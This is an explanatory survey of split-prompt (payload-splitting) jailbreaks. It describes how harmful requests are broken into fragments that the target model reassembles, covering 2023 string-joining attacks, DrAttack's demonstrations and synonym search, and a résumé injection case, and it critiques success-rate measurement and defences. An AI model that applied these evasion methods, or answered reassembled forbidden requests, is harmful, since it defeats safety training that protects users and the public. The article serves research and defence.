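# Split-prompt attacks: harmful requests that a language model reassembles in context

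## What a split-prompt attack is and how its success is measured

A split-prompt attack is a way of getting a language model to answer a request that it would refuse if the request arrived whole. The attacker breaks the request into fragments, which may be phrases, words, parts of words or partial descriptions, and places them all in one context. The attacker then has the model under attack, called the target model, reassemble the request and respond to it. *Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025) lists the technique under an older name, payload splitting, among the reusable patterns that practitioners have collected for attacking models.

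### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, based on the text that came before. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet and some of it abusive, criminal or dangerous. Without further training, the model can produce such material on request, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes one form of safety training, in which the training material includes harmful questions paired with refusals. The model learns a tendency to refuse from these examples. It has no list of banned requests, and nothing guarantees that the tendency extends to a request in an unfamiliar form.

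Safety training works well enough on plain requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave five commercial models 388 undisguised harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of them, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM-2 with none. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. Zou and colleagues' jailbreak leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of characters after it, which a search procedure has tuned to make the model likely to start its reply by complying. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DrAttack*, observed that the jailbreaks of the time mostly kept the harmful request in one piece, and proposed breaking it up.

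A model's context window holds everything the model can take into account when it replies, and engineers measure its capacity in tokens (words or pieces of words). In a chat product, the window contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, joined into one long text. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Earlier turns stay in the window while there is room, so the model can still use a fragment from the first turn in the sixth. An attacker can therefore put all the fragments in a single message, send them one by one, or scatter them through a long document.

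### The forbidden cake

Suppose an assistant is told never to discuss baking cakes. The instruction represents safety training, and baking cakes represents whatever the developer wants to keep out of the model's replies. If a user asks how to bake a cake, the assistant refuses. The user then gives it two pieces of text, "bake" and "a cake", and asks it to combine them into a question about how to do something and answer that question. The attack succeeds if the assistant replies with a recipe. Neither piece is forbidden on its own, since people also bake bread and buy cakes. Li and colleagues start from the observation that the verb and object of a real request can likewise be harmless separately but harmful together.

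The recipe appears only if the assistant accepts the fragments. A cautious assistant could refuse as soon as it sees "a cake", and the attacker would then have to cut the request more finely or choose vaguer words. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) note that a fragment in their own test material can reveal part of the purpose without stating the request. They require that no single fragment state the full request and that the fragments together imply it, and "bake" and "a cake" meet both conditions.

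The assistant must also recover the request the attacker intended, whether or not it writes that request out. An assistant that joins the pieces as "a cake bake" and describes a village fundraiser has not refused, but its answer contains no harmful information.

The assistant must then answer the question it has put together, and it may still decline because the question is about baking cakes. Fu and colleagues state that recovering the request is not enough to make an attack successful. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* that an input from which the model can easily recover the request may also reveal enough of the harmful meaning to trigger a refusal. Hiding the meaning better risks making the request unrecoverable.

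A split-prompt attack succeeds only if the target accepts the fragments, recovers the request, and answers it, so a single success rate doesn't show which step stops the failed attempts. For example, an attack would succeed 36% of the time against a target that accepts the fragments in 90% of attempts, recovers the request in 80% of those, and answers half of the requests it recovers. The rate would be the same for a target that accepts and answers everything but joins the pieces correctly in only 36% of attempts. Safety training protects the first target, but the second is protected only by poor reading comprehension, so improving its general ability without changing its safety training would make it easier to attack.

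### Reassembly by the target and reassembly by the attacker

In a related attack, the target model never sees the forbidden request. If the forbidden request were for a cake recipe, the user would ask what baking powder does, how hot an oven should be for a batter of eggs and flour, and how to stop a sponge from sticking to its tin, and then write the recipe without the target's help. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a second language model controlled by the attacker writes the sub-questions, puts them to the target and extracts what it needs from the replies. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the same procedure and notes that the attacker needs no jailbreak, since each question is harmless on its own. The attacker can also spread the questions over separate sessions with no shared context, as in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026)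 and *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from reports of real cyber incidents.

The literature tends to use the term "decomposition attack" whether the target model or the attacker's own model puts the pieces together, which can cause confusion. Mehta and colleagues list both *DrAttack* and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* as attacks that reassemble the pieces inside a single context window, but in the latter the attacker's own model gathers the answers. Here, "split-prompt attack" means only an attack in which the target does the reassembly.

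When the attacker combines the answers elsewhere, each prompt and reply can be harmless on its own, so a filter that examines them one at a time may find nothing. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the defender must connect a user's sessions, which means keeping records across conversations and deciding which of them belong together. In a split-prompt attack, the fragments, the instruction to combine them and, if the attack succeeds, the target's harmful reply are all in the same context. That context contains the information needed to catch the attack, though a defender can still miss it, for instance when the fragments are thousands of words apart.

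### Counting successes

Researchers report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, a term with at least two meanings. Yang and colleagues, who distinguish the two, tried each of 189 harmful questions five times, for a total of 945 attempts. The per-attempt rate is the share of those attempts that succeeded, and the per-question rate is the share of questions for which at least one attempt succeeded. A developer can use the per-attempt rate to estimate how often a given message will get through. The per-question rate is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve, because they can try again after a refusal and need only one useful reply.

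If every question gets the same number of attempts, the per-question success rate is always at least as high as the per-attempt rate, and the gap depends on how the successes are spread across the questions. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts on a question succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 20% and five attempts, this is about 67%. But if attempts always succeed on a fifth of the questions and never on the others, both rates are 20%.

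Real results fall in between. When Yang and colleagues put their questions to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, without any attack, 12.59% of attempts succeeded, and 27.16% of questions succeeded at least once. If every question had been equally likely to succeed on each attempt, about 49% would have succeeded at least once, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of questions that the model was prone to answer.

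The number of attempts matters just as much, because a per-question success rate is close to meaningless without it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 392 attempts, a number taken from a published experiment, the request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Those figures for Llama-3.1-70B also illustrate the direct-request baseline, which is the success rate of the same harmful requests when stated whole. An attack that succeeds on 60% of questions has achieved a lot if the model answers only 1% of them when asked directly, but little if it answers 55%. A high baseline may also mean that the requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a collection of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts with published baselines of 31% to 52%, and found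 that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

An attack should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the same 160 prompts, unaltered, and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, with the output randomness set high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, a higher rate than several elaborate jailbreaks had achieved. The published baseline for that model was 31%, based on a single reply per prompt and a slightly different scoring system.

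Even a fair baseline of this kind doesn't isolate the effect of the splitting, because an attack prompt usually contains other things, such as instructions about the form of the answer. For a closer control, Fu and colleagues insert the whole request into the same document that would otherwise contain the fragments and follow it with the same neutral question, so the main difference between the two conditions is whether the request is split.

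### The judge

A judge decides whether each reply fulfils the harmful request. The judge may be a person, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, a second language model with written instructions, or a simple search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry". Phrase searches are quick to run and were common in early work, but Li and colleagues rejected them because they produced too many false positives and false negatives, and used a GPT model and human raters instead.

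Searching for refusal phrases works especially badly for split-prompt attacks. The assistant that described a village fundraiser did not refuse, so a phrase search would record a successful attack. To avoid this, the judge has to compare the reply with the original request, which the target never saw in one piece. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to decide whether each reply was a harmful answer to the plain question. Fu and colleagues gave a language model the original request and the reply, asked for a score from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a success.

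An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges over the same replies. On 520 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a single attack, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one of the researchers, labelling the replies by hand, got 5.0%. Some of the disagreement came from errors, as when a moderation tool that read the replies without the requests flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from the cutoff. When a judge scored replies from two models on a scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Fu and colleagues chose a strict rule by comparison, which will tend to understate partial successes. Such differences are one reason why success rates from different papers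 can't be compared directly.

### AdvBench

Several studies of split-prompt attacks draw their harmful requests from AdvBench, a set that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 to test their own jailbreak. The relevant part is a list of harmful behaviours written as instructions, on themes including cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination and dangerous or illegal advice. Zou and colleagues reported 500 of these instructions, but later users count 520. They counted a test as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the instruction asked. They chose material that most safety-trained models of the time already refused to produce when asked directly. They did not intend the set to define what models should refuse, and they expected that it might need revision as developers changed their rules.

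AdvBench has since become a default. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that no other dataset was reused in more of them. Li and colleagues sampled their test requests from AdvBench, and Fu and colleagues used its first 100 entries in their main experiment. But Yang and colleagues took their 189 questions from a different collection, and Reza and colleagues used AdvBench only to supplement HADES, a set of 750 requests that supplies a harmful keyword or phrase for each request.

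## Joining strings: the payload-splitting attacks of 2023

The split-prompt attacks of early 2023 grew out of the observation that a chat model can carry out simple programming steps written in plain English. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could store pieces of text under names, join them and treat the result as an instruction. In one harmless demonstration, they stored "Write a Twitter thread" under one letter and "on inflation" under another, then told ChatGPT to write down the joined text and answer it. ChatGPT wrote out the whole sentence and then produced the thread.

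### A method borrowed from malware

The technique takes its name from computer security, where the payload is the part of a malicious program that does the damage. A virus scanner can look for known patterns in that code, so malware authors sometimes break the payload into pieces, none of which triggers the scanner, and reassemble them on the victim's machine. Kang and colleagues split a prompt in the same way and had the model put the pieces back together.

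The malware comparison fits well where the defender runs a separate filter on incoming prompts. Like the scanner, the filter checks the pieces, detects nothing harmful, and passes them to a more capable system that can join them. But a computer has no rule against running malware, so a payload that gets past the scanner will usually run. A language model has learned to refuse harmful requests, and it also joins the pieces. In the Twitter example, ChatGPT wrote out the full sentence before answering it. If it did the same with a harmful request, its context would contain the same text as the direct request. The comparison explains how fragments get past a filter, but not why a model would answer a request it has just written out when it would refuse the same request from a user.

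Kang and colleagues extend the comparison. The only way to predict what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it, and they infer that this limits what a filter can detect by reading a prompt before the model has processed it. This is a reasonable worry about elaborate instructions, but it matters less for their attack, which joins three strings. A filter could perform that single, predictable operation before checking the text.

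### The test against OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's products had three safeguards visible to users: a filter on the prompt, a filter on the reply, and training that led the model to give useless answers to malicious requests. Kang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it triggered none of the three. They wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, other scams and fake product promotion.

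Thirteen of the 25 requests succeeded without an attack, including every scam and every product promotion. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered those uses malicious. An attack could make a difference in the other 12 scenarios, and splitting the request succeeded in 11 of them (92%), failing only for a phishing email. Misspelling or replacing the sensitive words succeeded in all 25 scenarios, as did wrapping the request in a story told over several prompts.

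The 92% figure is weaker evidence for splitting than it appears, because the prompt also described an imaginary model with no restrictions and asked for an example of its output, which is a jailbreak technique in its own right. Kang and colleagues did not test the two techniques separately. They worked with ChatGPT and several GPT-3 models but reported only one set of success rates, without saying which model it came from. They also needed up to nine tries to write each prompt, so the result is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve than to the success rate of a single attempt.

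Splitting alone did not always get past the input filter. In one test, which asked for a scam email about pandemic relief money, the filter caught the request when it was misspelled or split, but missed it when it was both.

Kang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI on 3 January 2023. By the time they released the paper in February, OpenAI had updated its models and many of the original prompts no longer worked, but modified versions still produced malicious text.

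### One technique under several names

Others described the same idea at about the same time, under different names. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) treats "token smuggling" and "fragmentation concatenation" as synonyms for payload splitting. It traces the first name to a Reddit post from 2023 and the second to Learn Prompting, an online guide that Schulhoff published in 2022.

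The name "payload splitting" covers attacks that cut the request in different places. Kang and colleagues mostly cut a sentence between words, so a sensitive word could stay whole. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, use "payload splitting" and "token smuggling" for cutting up the sensitive words themselves. A filter that searches for a banned word may catch the first kind of split but will miss the second unless it joins the pieces first.

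Schulhoff and colleagues ran the HackAPrompt competition in May and June 2023. More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts, trying to make one of three models abandon an assigned task, such as translation, and print either a set phrase or a secret key. The phrase was harmless, so the competition tested whether a model would keep to its instructions, and its results don't measure how well payload splitting defeats safety training. Some challenges rejected any input that contained the key word of the phrase. Such a rule works almost exactly like a virus scanner, and splitting the word is an obvious way around it. One challenge banned the word's individual letters, and splitting cannot get around that ban.

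Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the attacks into 29 techniques. They placed payload splitting under "task deflection", their term for getting a model to do something by disguising it as another task. Wei and colleagues instead group it with ciphers and deliberate misspellings, as a way of obscuring words. Both descriptions are accurate, since the attack hides the request and gives the model the harmless-looking task of joining text.

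Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 1,000 of the competition prompts to estimate how common each technique was. GPT-4 agreed with their own labels about 75% of the time, so around 250 prompts would be in the wrong category. The resulting count can identify the most popular techniques but is unreliable for uncommon ones. Even the popular ones are in some doubt, because the paper's text and a figure caption give different techniques as the most common after simple and compound instructions. The count also measures how often competitors used a technique, not how well it worked, and they may have used it often because it kept failing.

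### Payload splitting against GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues provide a better test of payload splitting against safety training. They took 32 harmful requests that matched or closely resembled ones OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. They put each request to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo under 30 conditions, one of which was asking directly, with the randomness of the output turned off. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear, but did not grade the harmful answers for quality or accuracy.

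Their version of payload splitting was more elaborate than plain string joining. GPT-4 first picked out the sensitive words in a request, and only those words were cut into pieces and stored under names. The prompt included a demonstration with a correct answer to a harmless question about the moons of Jupiter, in which the word "Galilean" was split into three pieces. It ended with an instruction to answer without writing out the reassembled request.

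The table gives the share of the 32 requests that drew a harmful answer under payload splitting and a selection of the other conditions.

| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Payload splitting | 34% | 59% | 9% |
| Request and reply in Base64, a way of encoding text | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Request hidden among unrelated tasks | 44% | 47% | 25% |
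| Role play as an immoral character | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 3% |

Payload splitting was middling on GPT-4, where 11 other conditions did better. On Claude it was the most effective technique apart from three that combined several methods, and it succeeded on 19 of 32 requests, none of which had worked when made directly. Claude refused every request that came with the role play in the table, and Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. That training evidently did little to stop requests split into pieces. With only 32 requests, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 52% for GPT-4 and from about 42% to 74% for Claude, so the gap between the two models could be much narrower than it looks.

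Many of the attacks failed because the model misunderstood the request or wandered off topic, not because it refused. GPT-4 gave unclear replies of this kind to nine of the split requests and Claude to five. In one published example, Claude was asked to write a social media profile for an extremist. It put the words in the wrong order and returned a short description of the profile instead of the profile itself. The assistant that read the cake fragments as "a cake bake" made the same kind of mistake.

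Wei and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that payload splitting does not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model cannot understand such complex inputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 12 unclear replies, more than either of the other models, but it refused 17 of the requests. It also correctly answered a harmless control question about unicorns that was split the same way, so it could reassemble at least some requests. The explanation fits the Base64 attack much better, since 91% of the replies were unclear and the model also failed the control question.

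Li and colleagues later wrote in *DrAttack* that early decomposition attacks had little success. That is fair for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where splitting raised the success rate from one request in 32 to three in 32. It is hard to defend for GPT-4, where the rate rose from 3% to 34%, and wrong for Claude, if they meant to include the version that Wei and colleagues tested. The remark may describe plain string joining better, but neither 2023 paper measured that on its own, because one added an imaginary unrestricted model and the other a demonstration. *DrAttack* also relies on a harmless demonstration, so Wei and colleagues' version is closer to it than the remark implies.

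### The plain form since 2023

These results describe models that are more than three years old, and a recent success rate for plain string joining against a leading model is hard to find. Some evidence suggests that developers quickly blocked the early versions of the attack. When Schulhoff and colleagues tested a newer version of ChatGPT with the competition prompts that had worked on the older one, the prompts did poorly. They took this as a sign that OpenAI was working to block such attacks. The result covers all the techniques together, so it doesn't show how well payload splitting worked on the newer version.

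The plain form is also easy to spot. *SafeScientist* (2025), a paper on the safety of AI agents that do scientific research, lists attack types and their warning signs. It describes code that stores several strings and then joins them as a "tell-tale sign" of a split payload. A monitor that looks for this sign can flag the code without working out what the joined text would be. It may also raise false alarms, because programmers routinely join strings.

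Researchers still use Wei and colleagues' version as a standard test. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tests a defence against six automatic methods of rewriting harmful requests, including this one. The other five try to persuade the model with arguments.

The term "payload splitting" has spread to attacks with a different structure. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) applies it to a job applicant who scatters the pieces of a hidden instruction through a résumé, so that a screening model puts them together while summarising the document and rates the applicant highly. The model still does the reassembly, but the attacker wants to control its task rather than extract a forbidden answer. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) defines payload splitting in the usual way, but its examples state the whole task at the start and divide only the harmful content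 into numbered steps, so the model has very little to reassemble.

Payload splitting can also use images. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) describes a 2023 attack by Gong and colleagues that breaks an instruction into fragments, puts them into images as printed words, and leaves the target model to read and join them.

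## DrAttack: phrases reassembled by following a harmless example

Wei and colleagues gave the target a worked example about the moons of Jupiter, but their prompt still looked like a small program, with pieces of text stored under names. DrAttack, which Li and colleagues published in November 2024, relies more on its example. The target sees a harmless request taken apart, put back together and answered. It then receives the parts of the forbidden request in the same layout. If the attack works, the target reassembles and answers that request too. A script prepares the prompt with the help of a GPT model, so the attacker needs only the request and ordinary access to the target.

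### Building the prompt

In this example, the assistant again must not discuss baking cakes, and the request is "Write a tutorial on how to bake a cake". The script first produces a parsing tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar that groups words into phrases and those into larger phrases. It then merges neighbouring words of the same type and gives each resulting phrase one of four labels. "Write a tutorial" is the instruction, "on how" is the structure that holds the sentence together, "to bake" is a verb and "a cake" is a noun. Every word stays whole, unlike in Wei and colleagues' attack, which split "Galilean" in the middle.

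Next, the script prompts GPT to turn the harmful request into a harmless one with the same structure, replacing verbs and nouns but changing as little as possible. The result might be "Write a tutorial on how to bake a loaf". The script sends this request to the target model and saves the reply, which becomes part of the example that later misleads the target.

The demonstration shows the sentence pattern with labelled gaps, then the phrases that fill the gaps, then the completed request about the loaf with its answer. The prompt then supplies the phrases of the cake request and leaves the target to assemble and answer it. Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without further training, an ability called in-context learning. Earlier attacks exploited it with harmful examples, which showed a model answering forbidden questions. Li and colleagues use only harmless examples,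 which show the target how to put a request together.

In the last step, the script searches for synonyms. It might change "to bake" to "to prepare" and "a cake" to "a sponge". It replaces only verbs and nouns, because the harm usually lies in their combination, and discards any version whose meaning differs too much from the original. To measure the difference, it converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the meanings are similar.

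The script tries the surviving versions on the target and ranks the replies with the same tool:

score = cos(reply, opposite answer) − cos(reply, wanted answer)

The lowest score is best. For the cake, the wanted answer might be "Here is how to bake a cake" and the opposite "Here is how to throw away a cake". The opposite penalises a reply that mentions cakes throughout but describes the wrong action. The script writes both sentences from the request and has no real recipe to compare with, so a low score means that the reply is on the right topic, not that the recipe would work.

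Because of this search, DrAttack usually sends the target several prompts per request. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues report an average of 12.9 queries per success on GPT-4. Their success rates are therefore measured per question rather than per prompt.

### Why the prompt avoids asking for reassembly

Splitting the request also means that it no longer reads as a request, since "to bake" and "a cake" are only phrases in a list. Kang and colleagues solved this by telling the model to join the pieces and answer the result. Li and colleagues object that plain joining would recreate the original prompt, which the target can then refuse. They also expect that explicitly telling the target to join the pieces while answering would make it focus on them and recognize the request they form. With a demonstration, the target completes the request as it follows the example's pattern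 to an answer, and much of the surrounding text is about the example's harmless subject, a loaf.

The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kang and colleagues' explicit instruction to join the pieces usually worked, although it had the help of an imaginary unrestricted model. The example prompts that Li and colleagues print are also more explicit than their description suggests. They include an instruction to give one joined answer and a description of how the pieces relate to each other, and leave out only the forbidden request as a single sentence.

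In one printed reply, Llama 2 writes that sentence itself, restating the whole request before listing steps. Having the full request in the context evidently does not always trigger a refusal, at least when the model has written it at the start of a compliant answer.

### Refusal and attention

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes a reply. Li and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how close a model was to refusing. They took typical refusals, such as those that begin "I am sorry", and averaged the probabilities that two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, gave to the first five tokens. Both models strongly favoured a refusal after a direct request, but the probability was much lower after a DrAttack prompt. The researchers used open models because they needed access to the token probabilities, so applying the result to GPT-4 relies on analogy.

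The result shows that the attack affects the opening words of the reply, where a refusal normally begins, but not that splitting the request is the reason. A demonstration that begins with a cheerful agreement would make an apology less likely even if the request after it were whole. A model that failed to understand the fragments would probably not apologise either.

A second measurement tests concealment more directly. Li and colleagues sampled 50 harmful requests and ran the original requests, their separate phrases, and the assembled DrAttack prompts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text for harmful content. The phrases scored well below the originals in every category. The assembled prompts scored slightly higher than the phrases in several categories but still below the originals, and for self-harm they scored even lower than the phrases. So the attack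 does hide harmful meaning from a separate filter. However, the target model is much better than the filter at interpreting text, and it has to recover the request to answer it.

The published abstract explains this differently, saying that decomposition reduces the model's "attention on harmful words". Attention here means the weights that determine how much information a model draws from each earlier token as it processes a new one. The published paper does not measure these weights and offers only the fall in refusal probability as evidence. The earlier version included a picture of the attention weights for one request to Llama 2 and commented that a successful attack could lower the average attention on particular phrases. Its abstract described obscuring malicious intent and did not mention attention. The published version added the attention claim to the abstract but dropped the picture,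 which was the only direct evidence for it.

That picture would have been weak evidence anyway. Attention weights over the preceding tokens add up to one, so a long demonstration lowers the average weight available to every phrase, harmful or not. A fair test would compare the split prompt with a prompt of the same length containing the unsplit request. Until someone reports such a test, "attention" is best read as a metaphor for how well the model detects the harm.

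### The GPT-4 result

Li and colleagues ran DrAttack once on the first 100 harmful instructions in AdvBench, against nine models, and compared it with six other attacks. Some of these, such as Zou and colleagues' attack, tune a prompt using the internals of an open model and then transfer it to closed ones. Others need only ordinary access. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction.

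On GPT-4, DrAttack succeeded on 80% of the requests according to human judges and 63% according to a GPT judge. According to the published abstract, the 80% figure is 65 points above the previous best. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval around 80% is about 71% to 87%. The effective sample may be a little smaller because later work found duplicate entries in AdvBench, as Luo and Han (2026) note in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*.

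Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the human and GPT judges to disclaimers. A model may provide the forbidden content and add a warning against using it, and a GPT judge can then class the whole reply as safe where a person would not. This is plausible, but their procedure probably also widened the gap. Several people read each reply, and the researchers counted it as harmful if at least one reader did. If five people each independently misjudged a harmless reply 5% of the time, at least one of them would call it harmful about 23% of the time. The rule makes it unlikely that a harmful reply is missed, but it also produces a higher success rate than a majority vote would.

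Disclaimers also can't explain the results in the earlier version, where the GPT judge gave higher rates than the people for both Llama 2 models. In that version, the researchers warned of the opposite error, in which harmful-sounding words lead the GPT judge to label a harmless text as harmful.

Both kinds of judge saw the reply without the request. They were asked whether the text was harmful, dangerous, toxic or unsafe, but not whether it did what the attacker wanted. The printed examples suggest that this matters, because two of the replies are not refusals but wouldn't help an attacker much. GPT-3.5's reply to a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities recommends choosing a suitable programming language and testing the result in a controlled environment, but contains no exploit. Llama 2's plan for disrupting a city's transport includes building bike lanes.

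To check how faithful the replies were, Li and colleagues had an uncensored model answer the direct requests and measured how similar the target's replies were to those answers. Replies to DrAttack were about as similar as replies to earlier attacks. This measure reflects topic and wording, so a vague reply can score well.

Judges tend to disagree more about attacks that disguise the request. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) compares human and GPT-4 verdicts across five models and three sets of harmful requests. The two agree on more than 99% of replies to direct requests and about 94% of replies to Zou and colleagues' attack, but on only 70% for DeepInception, whose fictional framing often draws replies that are fictional or off the point. If the human and GPT judges of DrAttack saw the same 100 replies from GPT-4, a 17-point difference means they agreed on at most 83%.

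Repeated tries may also inflate DrAttack's success rates. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests up to 15 times each and counted a request as successful if any reply was harmful. On GPT-3.5, 56% of the requests succeeded, compared with only 7% on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The requests and the judge differ from those in the DrAttack test, but the low GPT-4o figure suggests that retries explain little of DrAttack's 80% success rate on GPT-4, though they could explain a good deal of its success on GPT-3.5.

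DrAttack's lead over rival attacks is less certain than its success rate, because in the earlier version Li and colleagues took many of the rivals' results from other papers with their own judges and settings.

The abstract of that earlier version also gives a different headline number, a 78.0% success rate on GPT-4, described as 33.1 points above the previous best. The body of the paper reports 84.6% by human judges and 62.0% by the GPT judge. The 33.1-point lead comes from the GPT judge's results, where AutoDAN, a rival attack, scored 28.9%. No GPT-4 result in the comparison tables is 78.0%. The nearest is 78.4%, the GPT judge's rate for GPT-3.5, so the 78.0% could be a copying error.

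The change from 78% to 80% therefore doesn't reflect a small improvement in the attack. Between the two versions, the human rate fell from 84.6% to 80% and the GPT judge's rate rose from 62% to 63%, while the sample grew from about 52 of AdvBench's 520 entries to 100. Chance could easily produce shifts of that size.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Li and colleagues also changed one part of the attack at a time. They give these results as charts, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

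The researchers first compared three kinds of demonstration. One was unrelated to the request. Another came from letting the script replace any phrase, which might turn the cake tutorial into a request to draw a map of how to cross a river. The third kept the main part of the sentence and changed only the lesser phrases, as in the tutorial on baking a loaf. The third kind worked best, and the researchers call it essential to the attack.

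This fits the paper's account of reassembly. A target model that has just seen "to bake" and "a loaf" combined has very little to work out when it reaches "to bake" and "a cake". But a close example also yields an answer with ingredients and numbered steps, a format the model can reuse for the forbidden request. The comparison can't separate these two benefits.

The form of the example answer also matters. Before saving the target's reply to the harmless request, the script prompted the target to answer step by step and to open with an expression of agreement. Demonstrations with these features led to more successes than plain ones. Zou and colleagues tuned a string of characters to get a similar compliant opening, while DrAttack uses an example. Part of DrAttack's success may therefore come from an ordinary jailbreak technique that would also help with an unsplit request. A control could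 test this by following the same demonstration with the forbidden request in one piece.

In the earlier version, the success rate also rose as the script went from one synonym for each phrase to five, especially on Llama 2. Splitting and the demonstration were in place throughout, so this measures what the synonym search adds to them but doesn't show how well synonyms would work alone. Some of the gain may simply come from having more prompts to try. A word game that assigns new meanings to the nouns before the main prompt also raised the rate, again mostly on Llama 2. The extra disguise may have made more difference there because Llama 2 was one of the harder targets.

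### Three defences

Li and colleagues tested three defences by checking how many previously successful prompts still worked with each one in place. DrAttack's success rate dropped only slightly under each. PAIR and DeepInception did much worse under one of the defences, which removes tokens at random.

The perplexity filter was the easiest to pass. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here the small and old GPT-2, and the filter rejects any text above a threshold. It is suited to catching attacks like Zou and colleagues', which add a string of near-gibberish. A DrAttack prompt is stilted but consists of ordinary English phrases, so passing this filter is weak evidence that it can hide a harmful request.

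OpenAI's moderation endpoint should be a harder test, since it is designed to detect harmful content. It sorts text into 11 categories, including violence, sexuality, hate speech and harassment. AdvBench also contains requests for help with cybercrime, which fit none of those four. The earlier version is unclear about whether the endpoint checked the prompts or the replies. If it checked only the prompts, the test left out the replies, where the attack is easier to catch because a successful reply contains the forbidden content in plain language. Later filters check the prompt and the reply together.

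The third defence, RA-LLM, deletes tokens at random and gives the model the shortened prompt. If the model now refuses, the defence rejects the original prompt. This is effective against attacks that depend on exact wording, since a few deletions can break them and leave the harmful request exposed. A DrAttack prompt contains no whole request to expose. With one token in ten missing, it will usually still contain "to bake", "a cake" and most of the demonstration, and the two phrases will still be separate.

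The researchers also tested the defence at mild settings. In the earlier version, they removed a tenth of the tokens and tested only one shortened copy of each prompt, so each result depended on a single random draw. Testing more copies would have given the defence more chances to produce a refusal.

All three defences are older than DrAttack, and none of them reassembles the phrases before checking them. The tests show that DrAttack gets past safeguards built for other attacks, but not how well it would work against a defender who knew about it.

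### Re-tests on newer models

In the earlier version, Li and colleagues attacked a June 2023 release of GPT-4 whose only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. For models released since 2025, the main evidence comes from *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common test system for 37 attacks, including DrAttack. DrAttack succeeded on 32.0% of requests to GPT-5.2, 54.0% to GPT-5.1, 56.0% to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 89.5% to Mistral Large 3, but only 5.5% to Claude Haiku 4.5.

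These rates can't be compared with the 80% on GPT-4 to measure progress. Wang and colleagues took their requests from a different collection, HarmBench, and counted only replies that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, scored 5 out of 5. That is a much stricter standard than requiring one person in a group to find the text harmful. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 is safer because the conditions were the same, and the rate fell from 54% on GPT-5.1 to 32% on GPT-5.2. The results include no baseline for direct requests, so they don't show how much of each rate is due to the attack.

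DrAttack remains relatively effective for an older attack. In a table by Wang and colleagues, only seven of the other 34 attacks did better on GPT-5.2. They conclude that fixed, single-message attacks are becoming less effective against the best-defended models, which often keep the success rates of such attacks below 20%. DrAttack's synonym search may help because it adapts the prompt to the target's replies.

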